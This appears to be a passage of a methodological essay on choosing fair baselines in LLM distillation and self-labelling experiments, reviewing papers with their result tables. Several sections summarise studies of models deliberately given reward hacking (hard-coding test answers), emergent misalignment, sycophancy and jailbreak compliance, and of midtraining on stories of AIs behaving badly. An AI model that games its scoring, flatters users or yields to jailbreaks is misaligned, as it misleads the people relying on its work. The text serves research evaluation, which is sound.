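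3. Turn those outputs into SFT targets. If a critic ranks four answers, the baseline trains on the winner. If a filter removes bad answers, it trains on the survivors, and if the teacher's critique leads to a revised draft, it trains on the revision. A baseline that trains on a random answer instead makes the benefit of selection look like a benefit of the new loss. Some teacher signals contain no text to imitate. In on-policy distillation, for example, the teacher may only score the student's tokens, so the researcher has to ask it for answers to the same prompts and record the extra cost.

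4. Tune the baseline as hard as the method. Both arms should get the same number of trial runs, and the researcher should choose settings and checkpoints on the same validation data. Giving both arms identical settings isn't enough, because a learning rate that suits DPO can be far too low for SFT. If the method gets twenty trial runs and the baseline one, the method can win through tuning alone.

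5. Match the number of training steps. Each update moves the student further from its starting point, which can help or hurt. If one arm makes more updates, the effect of training for longer gets mixed up with the effect of the method.

6. Report the untrained student's score, using the same evaluation prompts and settings. Without it, a method that merely damages the student less than the baseline does will appear to improve it.

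### Four budgets that can't all match

Suppose a teacher writes four answers of 500 tokens to each of 10,000 prompts, then ranks each set of four in one further call. The student trains by DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt. This takes 50,000 calls to the teacher and 20 million tokens of answers, of which the student trains on 10 million. A researcher could build at least four SFT baselines for this method:

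| Held equal | What the SFT baseline trains on | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts only | One unranked answer to each of the 10,000 prompts | Does the whole pipeline beat the simplest use of this teacher? |
| Teacher outputs | The top-ranked answer to each prompt | Does DPO add anything once the teacher has picked its best answer? |
| Teacher tokens | One answer to each of 40,000 prompts | Should the teacher write and rank several answers per prompt, or cover more prompts? |
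| Student compute | The top-ranked answers, for about 2.7 passes | Does DPO beat training for longer on the best answers? |

The factor of 2.7 comes from a common rule of thumb that training on a token takes about three times as much compute as running a forward pass on it. DPO trains on 10 million tokens and runs the frozen reference model on the same 10 million, which together take as much compute as forward passes on 40 million tokens. One pass of SFT over 5 million tokens takes as much as forward passes on 15 million. With equal batch sizes, the two arms would make the same number of updates, so matching the number of steps would not match their compute.

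Matching two budgets usually makes another unequal. SFT on all four answers to every prompt would match both the prompts and the teacher's 20 million tokens. But it would use 60 million units of student compute, leave out the 10,000 ranking calls and train the student on answers that the teacher ranked last.

The second baseline tests a claim about a training method most directly, because both arms benefit from the same teacher outputs. The third is more informative for a developer who pays for each teacher token. Unless a paper states which budget it matched, readers can't tell which question its result answers.

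### The amount of data changes the answer

Even a well-matched comparison holds only for the amount of data it used. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with distillation using 10,000 to 939,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and responses. The SFT students trained on the dataset's responses. The distilled students learned to match the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher, partly on those responses and partly on text they generated themselves. The teacher was also trained with SFT on the same examples.

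The table shows how far distillation was ahead of SFT, in points averaged over five benchmarks. A negative number means that SFT was ahead.

| Student | 10,000 examples | 40,000 | 150,000 | 939,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | +0.6 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3B | +2.4 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 8B | +2.1 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

For the two larger students, distillation's advantage is more than two points at 10,000 examples but disappears with all 939,000, so whether a study recommended distillation would depend on how much data it used. The paper describes this decline as general, but the smallest student shows no such trend. The paper's text also mentions gains of up to 5% at 10,000 examples, about twice the largest average difference in its detailed results.

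Part of distillation's advantage on small datasets may come from longer training. The distilled students started from the SFT students and trained for two more epochs (passes through the data). With 10,000 examples and batches of 128, the SFT arm made about 156 updates and the distilled arm about 312. SFT also reused the settings chosen for distillation. Training SFT for four epochs would show how much of the two-point gain remains when both arms train equally long. With 939,000 examples, the SFT arm already makes about 14,700 updates, so the extra training probably matters less.

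Liu and colleagues then replaced the 8B student's teacher with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had much broader post-training. With the full dataset, the distilled student's average rose by about four points. They conclude that distillation still helps when the teacher knows something the student can't easily learn from the dataset. The four points are a teacher effect under distillation. Finding the method effect with the new teacher would also require SFT on that teacher's answers. They did run this baseline with the original teacher, and it scored 50.5, against 51.5 for distillation.

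### When training on a teacher makes the student worse

A baseline with a matched teacher and budget can still be unfairly weak, because SFT on another model's text can damage the student. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found such damage when they reran a well-known set of experiments and included the untrained student.

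In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned students of many sizes on worked solutions to mathematics problems (chains of thought) and compared the students only after training. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated this with the Qwen2.5 students, which had already been instruction-tuned, and found that in most configurations the student scored lower after fine-tuning than before. They suggest that these models already reasoned well and that fine-tuning overwrote some of this ability.

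Li, Yue and colleagues proposed mixing one part of a large teacher's solutions with four parts of a small teacher's. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on the mixture averaged 45.8 over five benchmarks, compared with 39.7 for the large teacher's solutions alone and 39.4 for the small teacher's. But Kajitsuka and colleagues noticed that the released code used an effective batch size of 20 for the mixture and 2 for the other arms. With the number of epochs fixed, the mixture got a tenth as many updates, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of the different training settings.

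They gave all the arms the larger batch size and trained a 7-billion-parameter student. On MATH-500, the large teacher's data now did at least as well as the mixture. When training makes a student worse, an arm with fewer updates can score higher because it stays closer to the starting model. The headline results used a 3-billion-parameter student, so this check casts doubt on them but doesn't directly overturn them.

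Chain-of-thought distillation did help on tasks where the teachers were far better than the students. Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 such tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles. The teachers scored on average more than 30 points higher than the students on these tasks, and most distilled students beat their starting scores. Each result comes from a single training run and most of the test sets have about 100 questions, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one task.

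They also used these tasks to test a common way of matching data. When comparing two teachers, Li, Yue and colleagues had kept only the problems that both solved. This gives each student the same number of examples, but it discards the harder problems that only the stronger teacher can solve. The scores below are averages over the 15 tasks and four student sizes.

| Teacher | All problems the teacher solved | Only problems both teachers solved |
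| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.0 | 64.3 |

The larger teacher is half a point ahead without the filter and 1.4 points behind with it. Both gaps are small for single runs, but they show that the choice of matching rule can reverse the ranking. The filtered comparison tests which teacher's explanations work better on problems both can solve. Someone deciding which teacher to use needs the unfiltered comparison, because solving more problems is part of what makes a teacher useful.

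Fine-tuning can lower mathematics scores even when the training data contains little or no mathematics. In experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned students on other models' answers to general chat prompts and tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems, which usually need long chains of reasoning. Qwen students' mathematics scores fell even when their teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students. Removing the few mathematics problems from the chat data made no difference.

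The loss varied widely between teacher-student pairs, so a researcher can't correct the baseline's score by a standard amount. The loss is especially likely to distort a comparison between SFT on a teacher's answers and a method that trains mostly on the student's own text. The SFT baseline may then score lower because it disrupts the student's reasoning, even if the new method has taught the student nothing. Testing both arms on skills that the training data doesn't cover would reveal this, as would adding a second baseline that mixes in some of the student's own answers. In the chat experiments, this mixing usually restored most of the lost performance.

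### Teachers that suit the student

The choice of teacher can also weaken the baseline. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the smallest students learned more from a small teacher, while larger students learned more from a large one. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5 student | 3B teacher | 72B teacher | Short solutions | Long solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
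| 0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5B | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The last two columns compare concise solutions from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model with longer, self-correcting solutions from a reasoning model of the same size. Students with up to 3 billion parameters score higher when trained on the short solutions. The small teacher is clearly better only for the 0.5-billion student. The gaps at 1.5 and 3 billion are 0.8 and 0.3 points, and a single AIME question changes the average by almost 0.7. The table also omits the untrained students' scores, so it can't show whether a small student learned less from the large teacher or was damaged more by it.

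How well a teacher suits a student depends on more than size. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar benchmark scores, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model as the student. One teacher was Qwen's post-trained model, and the researchers made the other by running RL directly on the 4-billion-parameter base model. The second teacher produced the better student on every benchmark they tested.

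The researchers explain this by how similar the models' next-token choices are. At each position $t$ in a response that the student writes, take the $k$ tokens that each model considers most likely. The overlap ratio is the average share of tokens that appear in both lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{|S_t^{\text{student}} \cap S_t^{\text{teacher}}|}{k}\right]$$

The RL-trained teacher had a higher overlap with the student at the start. The overlaps later converged, but the performance gap remained. This fits the idea that an early mismatch does lasting harm, although the two teachers also differed in other ways.

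A teacher that scores higher than its student can still undo what the student has learned. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that RL had already improved and distilled two teachers into it: the same model before RL, and a 7-billion-parameter relative that scored slightly higher than the student. Both teachers returned the student to roughly its level before RL. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had been through further RL produced much larger gains than the same teacher without it. The researchers conclude that a teacher needs both a compatible way of reasoning and knowledge the student hasn't already acquired.

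Both arms of a method comparison need the same teacher, but this doesn't always make the comparison fair, because a poor match between teacher and student may hurt SFT more or less than it hurts the new method. A researcher who tries several teachers for the new method and reports the best result should do the same for the baseline, using the same set of teachers.

When the student and teacher were poorly matched, Li, Zuo and colleagues rescued some failing runs with a short stage of SFT on the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation. Those answers belong in the log of teacher outputs, and the SFT baseline should have access to them.

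### Reversing the content

Alignment researchers often train models on documents or conversations that show good behaviour. If the student improves, the cause may be the good behaviour, the generator's writing style, the subject matter or the additional training. SFT on the same data can't separate these causes because it includes all of them.

A reversed-content control can. The researcher has the same generator write the same volume of text about the same situations, but with the opposite behaviour, and trains a second student on it. With a third student that skips this training, the gain splits into two parts:

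$$Y(\text{good}) - Y(\text{none}) = \underbrace{Y(\text{good}) - Y(\text{reversed})}_{\text{effect of the direction of the content}} + \underbrace{Y(\text{reversed}) - Y(\text{none})}_{\text{effect of the reversed data}}$$

If both datasets raise the score equally, the first part is zero and the good behaviour in the data can't explain the gain.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar case. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The student was a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems faced a temptation and behaved well. A second copy trained on the same amount of text in which the systems behaved badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

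The content of the documents mattered on multiple-choice questions that resembled them. The student trained on good behaviour gave the most aligned answers, followed by the one that skipped midtraining and then the one trained on bad behaviour. On seven chat evaluations, however, both midtrained students scored at least as well as the one that skipped midtraining, and their scores were similar to each other on five of the seven. The bad-behaviour student did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, and the good-behaviour student did better in a scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone. On agentic tasks, where the model acts over many steps, the three students' average scores didn't differ significantly.

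Without the second copy, the chat results would have looked like evidence that stories about well-behaved AI systems make a model behave better. OpenAI suggests instead that both sets of documents made alignment more salient to the model. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the topic from that of the extra training, because the third copy saw 340 million fewer tokens. A fourth copy, trained on documents from the same generators about an unrelated subject, would help separate them. Reversed content can't isolate the generators' influence because it isn't neutral.

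The control also assumes that the same models wrote both sets. OpenAI took its documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used six generators, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two versions of Olmo 3. The full collection averages 2,815 documents showing good behaviour and 2,780 showing bad behaviour per scenario. These similar counts don't guarantee that each generator wrote the same share of both halves, either in the full collection or in the smaller subset that OpenAI used. If a stronger generator wrote more of one half, the reversal would also change the teacher.

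Tice and colleagues used the same design on 6.9-billion-parameter models that they pretrained from scratch. On questions related to the documents, a model with no added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised this to 51%, and adding documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9%. On questions for which they had generated no documents, the rates were 40%, 40% and 6%. The extra text alone can't explain the improvement, since similar text with the opposite message didn't produce it. The questions were multiple-choice, and OpenAI also found that content mattered on tests of that kind.

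### Applying the checklist to Open Character Training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained small chat models to adopt a persona, such as humorous, loving or committed to human flourishing. The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each went through DPO, followed by SFT on text in which the model reflects on its own character. The data came from several sources:

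| Part of the data | Who wrote it |
| --- | --- |
| A "constitution" of about ten statements for each persona | The researchers |
| Training prompts | The public LIMA dataset, plus the researchers' own prompts, which Llama 3.3 70B expanded into a longer list |
| Chosen responses for DPO | GLM 4.5 Air, with the constitution in its instructions |
| Rejected responses for DPO | The student, without the constitution |
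| 12,000 transcripts of self-reflection and self-conversation | The student after DPO |

GLM 4.5 Air is far larger than any of the students and also judged some of the evaluations. The researchers compared their full method with three alternatives: giving the student persona instructions in its prompt, steering its internal activations, and stopping training after DPO.

Prompting and steering don't train the student on GLM's responses. When the full method beats them, the gain may come from the training method, from GLM's demonstrations of the persona, or from both. The main experiments don't include a baseline of plain SFT on GLM's chosen responses, which would separate the two. It would be easy to add, since the DPO loss already includes a small SFT term on these responses. It could also do well, because DPO and SFT tend to train the student toward the same target when the student writes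 the rejected responses.

Comparing the full method with stopping after DPO is more informative, because the second stage uses no new text from GLM. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. A classifier then predicted the persona from the second reply. When the trained model had been through the second stage, the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

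Those gains are large, but the full method also trained on 12,000 more transcripts than the DPO-only baseline. A step-matched control would fine-tune the DPO student on 12,000 more responses from GLM. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from more training on the persona, not from introspection. A second control could have GLM write the reflections, to test whether the student needs to write them itself.

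Tuning effort may also be unequal. The researchers refined the constitutions after testing early models trained with their method. The baselines' prompts and steering strengths would need similar tuning for the comparison to be fair.

The study includes a partial reversed-content control. One of its eleven personas is deliberately malicious, and GLM wrote the chosen responses for it too. Training on the malicious persona made Llama prefer traits such as being argumentative, whereas the loving and flourishing personas suppressed traits such as arrogance. GLM's ordinary style can't explain changes in opposite directions, so the constitutions must have had an effect. The control is only partial because some prompts also differed between personas.

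The researchers also report benchmark scores for the untrained students, which show side effects of the training. The Qwen results suggest that some of these had little to do with the persona:

| Qwen 2.5 7B | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 59.5 | 54.7 |
| Flourishing | 70.2 | 47.9 |
| Loving | 70.0 | 47.4 |
| Malicious | 67.2 | 35.6 |

All three personas raised the score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by 8 to 11 points. That opposite personas produced similar gains suggests the cause is something they share, such as GLM's text, the response format or the training itself. All three also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The malicious persona lowered it most, as expected from a constitution that calls for misleading advice, but the two benevolent personas still lowered it by about 7 points,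 with standard errors of only 1.2. Maiya and colleagues overlook this drop when they describe the malicious persona as the only source of notable losses.

The three students also became more alike. The average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The students may have converged on what the constitution describes, or on GLM's way of acting it out. Repeating the training with a different teacher would distinguish the two.

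## Having the student label its own training data

A teacher-matched baseline keeps the stronger model in the experiment and gives both arms equal access to it. A self-labelling control takes that model out, and the student writes or judges the training data itself. If the student still improves, the gain can't have come from knowledge that only a better model had. The total gain from a method with a strong teacher then splits into two parts:

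$$Y(\text{new},\text{strong}) - Y(\text{untrained}) = \underbrace{Y(\text{new},\text{strong}) - Y(\text{new},\text{self})}_{\text{what the outside teacher adds}} + \underbrace{Y(\text{new},\text{self}) - Y(\text{untrained})}_{\text{what the student gains alone}}$$

A laboratory with no stronger model to copy can count only on the second part.

### Four kinds of self-labelling

A student can replace the teacher at different points, and each kind of self-labelling removes only some of the ways a stronger model can influence training.

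| Variant | What the student does | Route it closes | What can still come from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own demonstrations | Writes the answers used for SFT | Demonstrations | A filter or reranker that picks among the answers |
| Own critiques and revisions | Comments on its drafts and rewrites them | Critiques and demonstrations | The principles it applies |
| Own preference labels | Chooses between two responses or scores one | Preference labels | The responses, if another model wrote them |
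| Own answers given extra context | Answers with a hint, a solution or a cleaner prompt | Demonstrations | The extra context |

None of these variants controls for who wrote the prompts or which model judges the result. The student may also have learned from a stronger model's answers during pretraining.

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own output, and in the simplest case it can't. Suppose the student samples an answer $y$ in the ordinary way and then trains on it with SFT. Averaged over all the answers it might have given, the first update is

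$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Training on unselected samples therefore pushes the student in no particular direction. A systematic change requires training answers that differ from the student's usual ones. The researcher can get them by always taking the likeliest token, keeping the best of several answers, having the student revise a draft, or changing the prompt. Whatever creates that difference is the method under test.

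### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful. The model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, then criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote it, often several times with different principles. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

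In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a model picked the one that better followed a principle. These labels, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model, which supplied the reward for RL.

Bai and colleagues compared models trained on AI-generated labels with models trained on human feedback. Among models with 52 billion parameters, crowdworkers found those trained on AI labels less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Neither group learned from a stronger model, so the comparison tests whether a model's labels can replace human ones.

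Even so, the arms differed in more than the labeller. In the earlier human-feedback data, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. For the new comparison, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Some of the advantage may therefore come from this change in instructions.

*Constitutional AI* doesn't use pure self-labelling, because the model that wrote the revisions had been trained on human feedback about helpfulness and the pretrained model that trained on them had not. The student could therefore learn indirectly from some of that feedback through the revisions.

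*RLAIF vs. RLHF* comes closer to isolating the labeller's effect. Researchers at Google trained PaLM 2 XS (extra-small) to summarise Reddit posts, using labels from either the much larger PaLM 2 L or a model of the student's own size. Human raters preferred the trained student to its SFT starting point 71% of the time with the larger model's labels and 68% of the time with the same-size model's labels. The larger labeller seems to have added little on this task.

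The small labeller wasn't quite the student. It was an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 XS, while the student had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. For helpful dialogue, the researchers used exactly the same checkpoint as labeller and starting student. The labeller rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was its average rating, weighted by the probability it gave each number:

$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

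The researchers rescaled this score to run from −1 to 1 and used it directly as the RL reward. Human raters preferred the trained student to the original 66% of the time. They did so 63% of the time when PaLM 2 L was the labeller, but that run also trained a separate reward model, so the difference doesn't show that a student labels better than a larger model.

The baseline in these experiments was the student before RL. Beating it shows that the student could improve with its own labels, but not that RL on those labels works better than a simpler use of them, such as SFT on the answers the student rated highest.

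### Training on the answer to a cleaner prompt

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used self-labelling against two failures in which misleading text changes a model's behaviour: sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's wrong opinion, and jailbreaking, where it complies with a harmful request because the request is framed as a story or role-play.

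In both cases the model may behave well when it gets the plain request, and the researchers used that plain-request answer as the training target. They called the plain version the clean prompt, and the version with the misleading text the wrapped prompt. Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has two steps:

$$y^* \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$$

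The starting model $\pi_{\theta_0}$ answers the clean prompt, and SFT then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Someone has to write the pairs of prompts, but the method doesn't need answers better than the model's own.

The researchers compared BCT with SFT on "stale" data, meaning answers written by an older model. For sycophancy, that model was GPT-3.5-Turbo. They tested each student on MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong option, and measured the percentage of questions on which the student avoided that option. They also measured its percentage accuracy on the ordinary questions.

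| Student | Avoids suggestion: untrained | Older model's answers | Own answers | MMLU: untrained | Older model's answers | Own answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
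| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 89.1 |

Training on their own answers made all five students less sycophantic and lowered their MMLU scores little or not at all. Training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers worked as well against sycophancy only for the smallest student, and it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score by almost 24 points.

This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't need a better teacher, but weaker evidence that self-written answers have a particular advantage. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were not the student's own, and they also came from a much weaker model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so either difference could explain the result. Separating the two explanations would take a third arm with answers from another current model about as strong as the student.

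On jailbreaks, the older models were closer to the students. Gemma 2 supplied the answers for the Gemma 3 students, and Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied them for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A good student resists most attacks but still answers harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Student | ClearHarm attacks that succeed (%): untrained | Older model's answers | Own answers | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered (%): untrained | Older model's answers | Own answers |
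| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 3.9 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 81.9 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 69.9 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 87.5 | 73.1 |

Neither source was better overall here. The two mostly moved the students to different points on the same trade-off between blocking attacks and avoiding needless refusals. The older model's answers led the Gemma students to block more attacks and refuse needlessly more often, but had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. After jailbreak training, all three students scored slightly lower on MMLU with the older model's answers than with the other source, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

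The study also compares methods while holding the source of the training answers fixed. The researchers ran DPO with the student's answer to the clean prompt as the chosen response and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. On sycophancy, DPO did better than BCT by 10.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but worse by 16.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which DPO left more sycophantic than before training. Both methods used only the student's own answers, so these differences come from the methods. A frontier developer relying on the result from the 2-billion-parameter student would have chosen the less effective method for reducing sycophancy.

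### Removing the selection step

BCT changes the prompt, whereas many other self-labelling methods keep it and select among the student's answers. A gain from these methods might come from the selection or just from SFT on self-written text. Africa and Mani (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, separated these two effects in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

They first gave models a known fault by fine-tuning them on bad examples. There were four faults:

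- Reward hacking, or gaming the way a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the answers to test cases.
- Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on risky financial advice makes a model harmful more broadly.
- A spurious correlation, in which the model treats any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign of a good rating.
- Sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

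Each faulty model then labelled new prompts and trained on its labels with SFT. Africa and Mani measured the change in the fault, in percentage points, from before this second round of training to after it. Five of their methods generate labels:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different decoding procedures, and a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model picks the best.
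- Multi-view keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. GPT-4o-mini checks the agreement.
- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its answer from 0 to 5 and trains it on the score followed by the answer.

The control, greedy self-training, takes a single answer per prompt by choosing the most likely token at every step. It has no scoring, filtering or revision. The researchers ran it on four models with five random seeds each, for 20 runs per fault. The table shows the mean change and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the fault became less common.

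| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy self-training | −7.1 (70%) | −0.8 (80%) | +1.2 (40%) | −0.7 (30%) |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +2.2 (28%) | +4.2 (12%) |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −3.9 (61%) | −1.7 (42%) |
| Multi-view | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +2.5 (36%) | +4.2 (20%) |
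| Self-refinement | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +0.1 (48%) | +7.8 (24%) |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | −2.7 (60%) | +6.0 (24%) |

Greedy self-training, the control, reduced reward hacking more than self-confidence, multi-view or self-rewarding did. Without it, a researcher could have attributed those methods' small reductions to their selection rules. The control barely changed average sycophancy, while four of the five methods increased it. Africa and Mani conclude that SFT on self-generated text drives the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and that selection or refinement drives the rise in sycophancy.

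The significance tests support this less strongly than the averages do. The researchers paired runs that shared a model and a seed. On sycophancy, only multi-view differed significantly from greedy self-training, by 7.2 points ($p = 0.042$). Self-confidence came close to significance ($p = 0.062$), but self-refinement did not ($p > 0.17$), despite its rise of 7.8 points. A standard correction for five comparisons would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and none of the differences would then be significant.

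The same caution applies to the control's own results. It reduced sycophancy in only 6 of 20 runs, which the paper treats as no significant increase ($p = 0.12$). It reduced reward hacking in 14 of 20 runs, which gives the same $p$-value in the same two-sided test. The average effect on reward hacking is larger, but the number of runs in which reward hacking fell isn't enough to establish that effect.

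On reward hacking, diverse decoding beat greedy self-training by 28.9 points ($p < 0.001$). But diverse decoding relies on an outside reranker, and multi-view relies on GPT-4o-mini. So on both faults, the clearest differences from the control came from label-generating methods that also use another model, and these differences can't show what the student's own judgement contributes.

Greedy self-training also differs from most of the other methods because they sample answers at random before selecting among them. Self-refinement is closer, since it starts from a greedy draft, but it samples the final version. A cleaner control would sample one answer the way the tested method does and skip the selection.

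Africa and Mani ran that control on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. With a single sampled answer, the changes were −17.1 for self-confidence, −14.6 for diverse decoding and −22.0 for self-rewarding. With 16 candidates, they shrank to −9.8, −9.8 and −7.3, respectively. More selection didn't help, which fits the paper's account of reward hacking. Running the same sweep on sycophancy, where selection supposedly causes the harm, would be more informative.

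Model size also matters, so a self-labelling result on a small model may not hold for a large one. With 70-billion-parameter models, none of ten runs reduced reward hacking, which rose by an average of 23.0 points. This result is exploratory because each condition had only one seed.

### Replacing some labels with a stronger model's

If the student needed better labels, labels from a stronger model should have helped. In a further experiment on reward hacking, Africa and Mani replaced a quarter or half of Llama 3.1 8B's self-generated labels with labels from either an 8-billion-parameter Llama without the induced fault or Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The changes below are averages over the five label-generating methods.

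| Share of labels replaced | Labels from the 8B model | Labels from the 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −19.5 | −24.9 |
| 25% | −27.8 | −11.7 |
| 50% | −39.0 | −2.4 |

The method reduced reward hacking more when the 8B model supplied more labels, but barely reduced it when the labels came from the 70B model, the stronger teacher.

The first row gives a rough idea of the noise. Neither column has any replaced labels in that row, so the two figures should measure the same thing, but they differ by 5.4. The changes in the lower rows are several times larger.

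The exact sizes are hard to interpret because the paper gives a starting rate of 22.78% for this experiment, and a rate can't fall by 39 percentage points from there. The figures may be relative changes, or the stated starting rate may be wrong. The paper also describes the 8B labeller as the instruction-tuned version in one place and the base version in another.

Africa and Mani suggest that the 70B model's labels may fit the student's distribution poorly, or that the 8B model's noisier labels may add useful variety, but the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. The 8B labeller also had an advantage unrelated to its size, because it was a relative of the student from before the researchers taught the student to cheat. Its labels could have just restored the earlier behaviour. Swapping labellers is still useful in any self-labelling study, because it measures the teacher effect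 directly instead of assuming it is positive.

### Giving the self-teacher the wrong solution

Extra context is harder to control, because it can bring in knowledge that the student lacks. On-policy self-distillation is on-policy distillation in which teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees a reference solution $r$ to the problem $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x, r, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

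Here $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The usual explanation for the method's gains is that the solution gives the teacher extra information, some of which the student learns. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested this by shuffling the solutions so that every problem came with the solution to a different one. The teacher's prompt kept the same format and still contained a worked solution.

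They trained Qwen3 students of three sizes on mathematics problems. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Student | AIME 2024: correct solution | Wrong solution | AIME 2025: correct solution | Wrong solution | HMMT 2025: correct solution | Wrong solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 66.7 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 61.7 | 30.6 | 42.2 |
| 4B | 31.4 | 40.3 | 21.7 | 32.5 | 13.6 | 22.8 |
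| 1.7B | 13.1 | 27.5 | 11.9 | 18.3 | 5.3 | 13.9 |

The wrong solution gave a higher score than the correct one in all nine comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one, the 8B student on AIME 2024. The content of the correct solution therefore can't explain the gains on these benchmarks. When the students trained on science problems, however, the wrong solutions gave the two smaller students no statistically significant advantage on any of the three science benchmarks. The 1.7B student scored 34.4 on MMLU-Pro with the wrong solutions and 39.4 with the correct ones.

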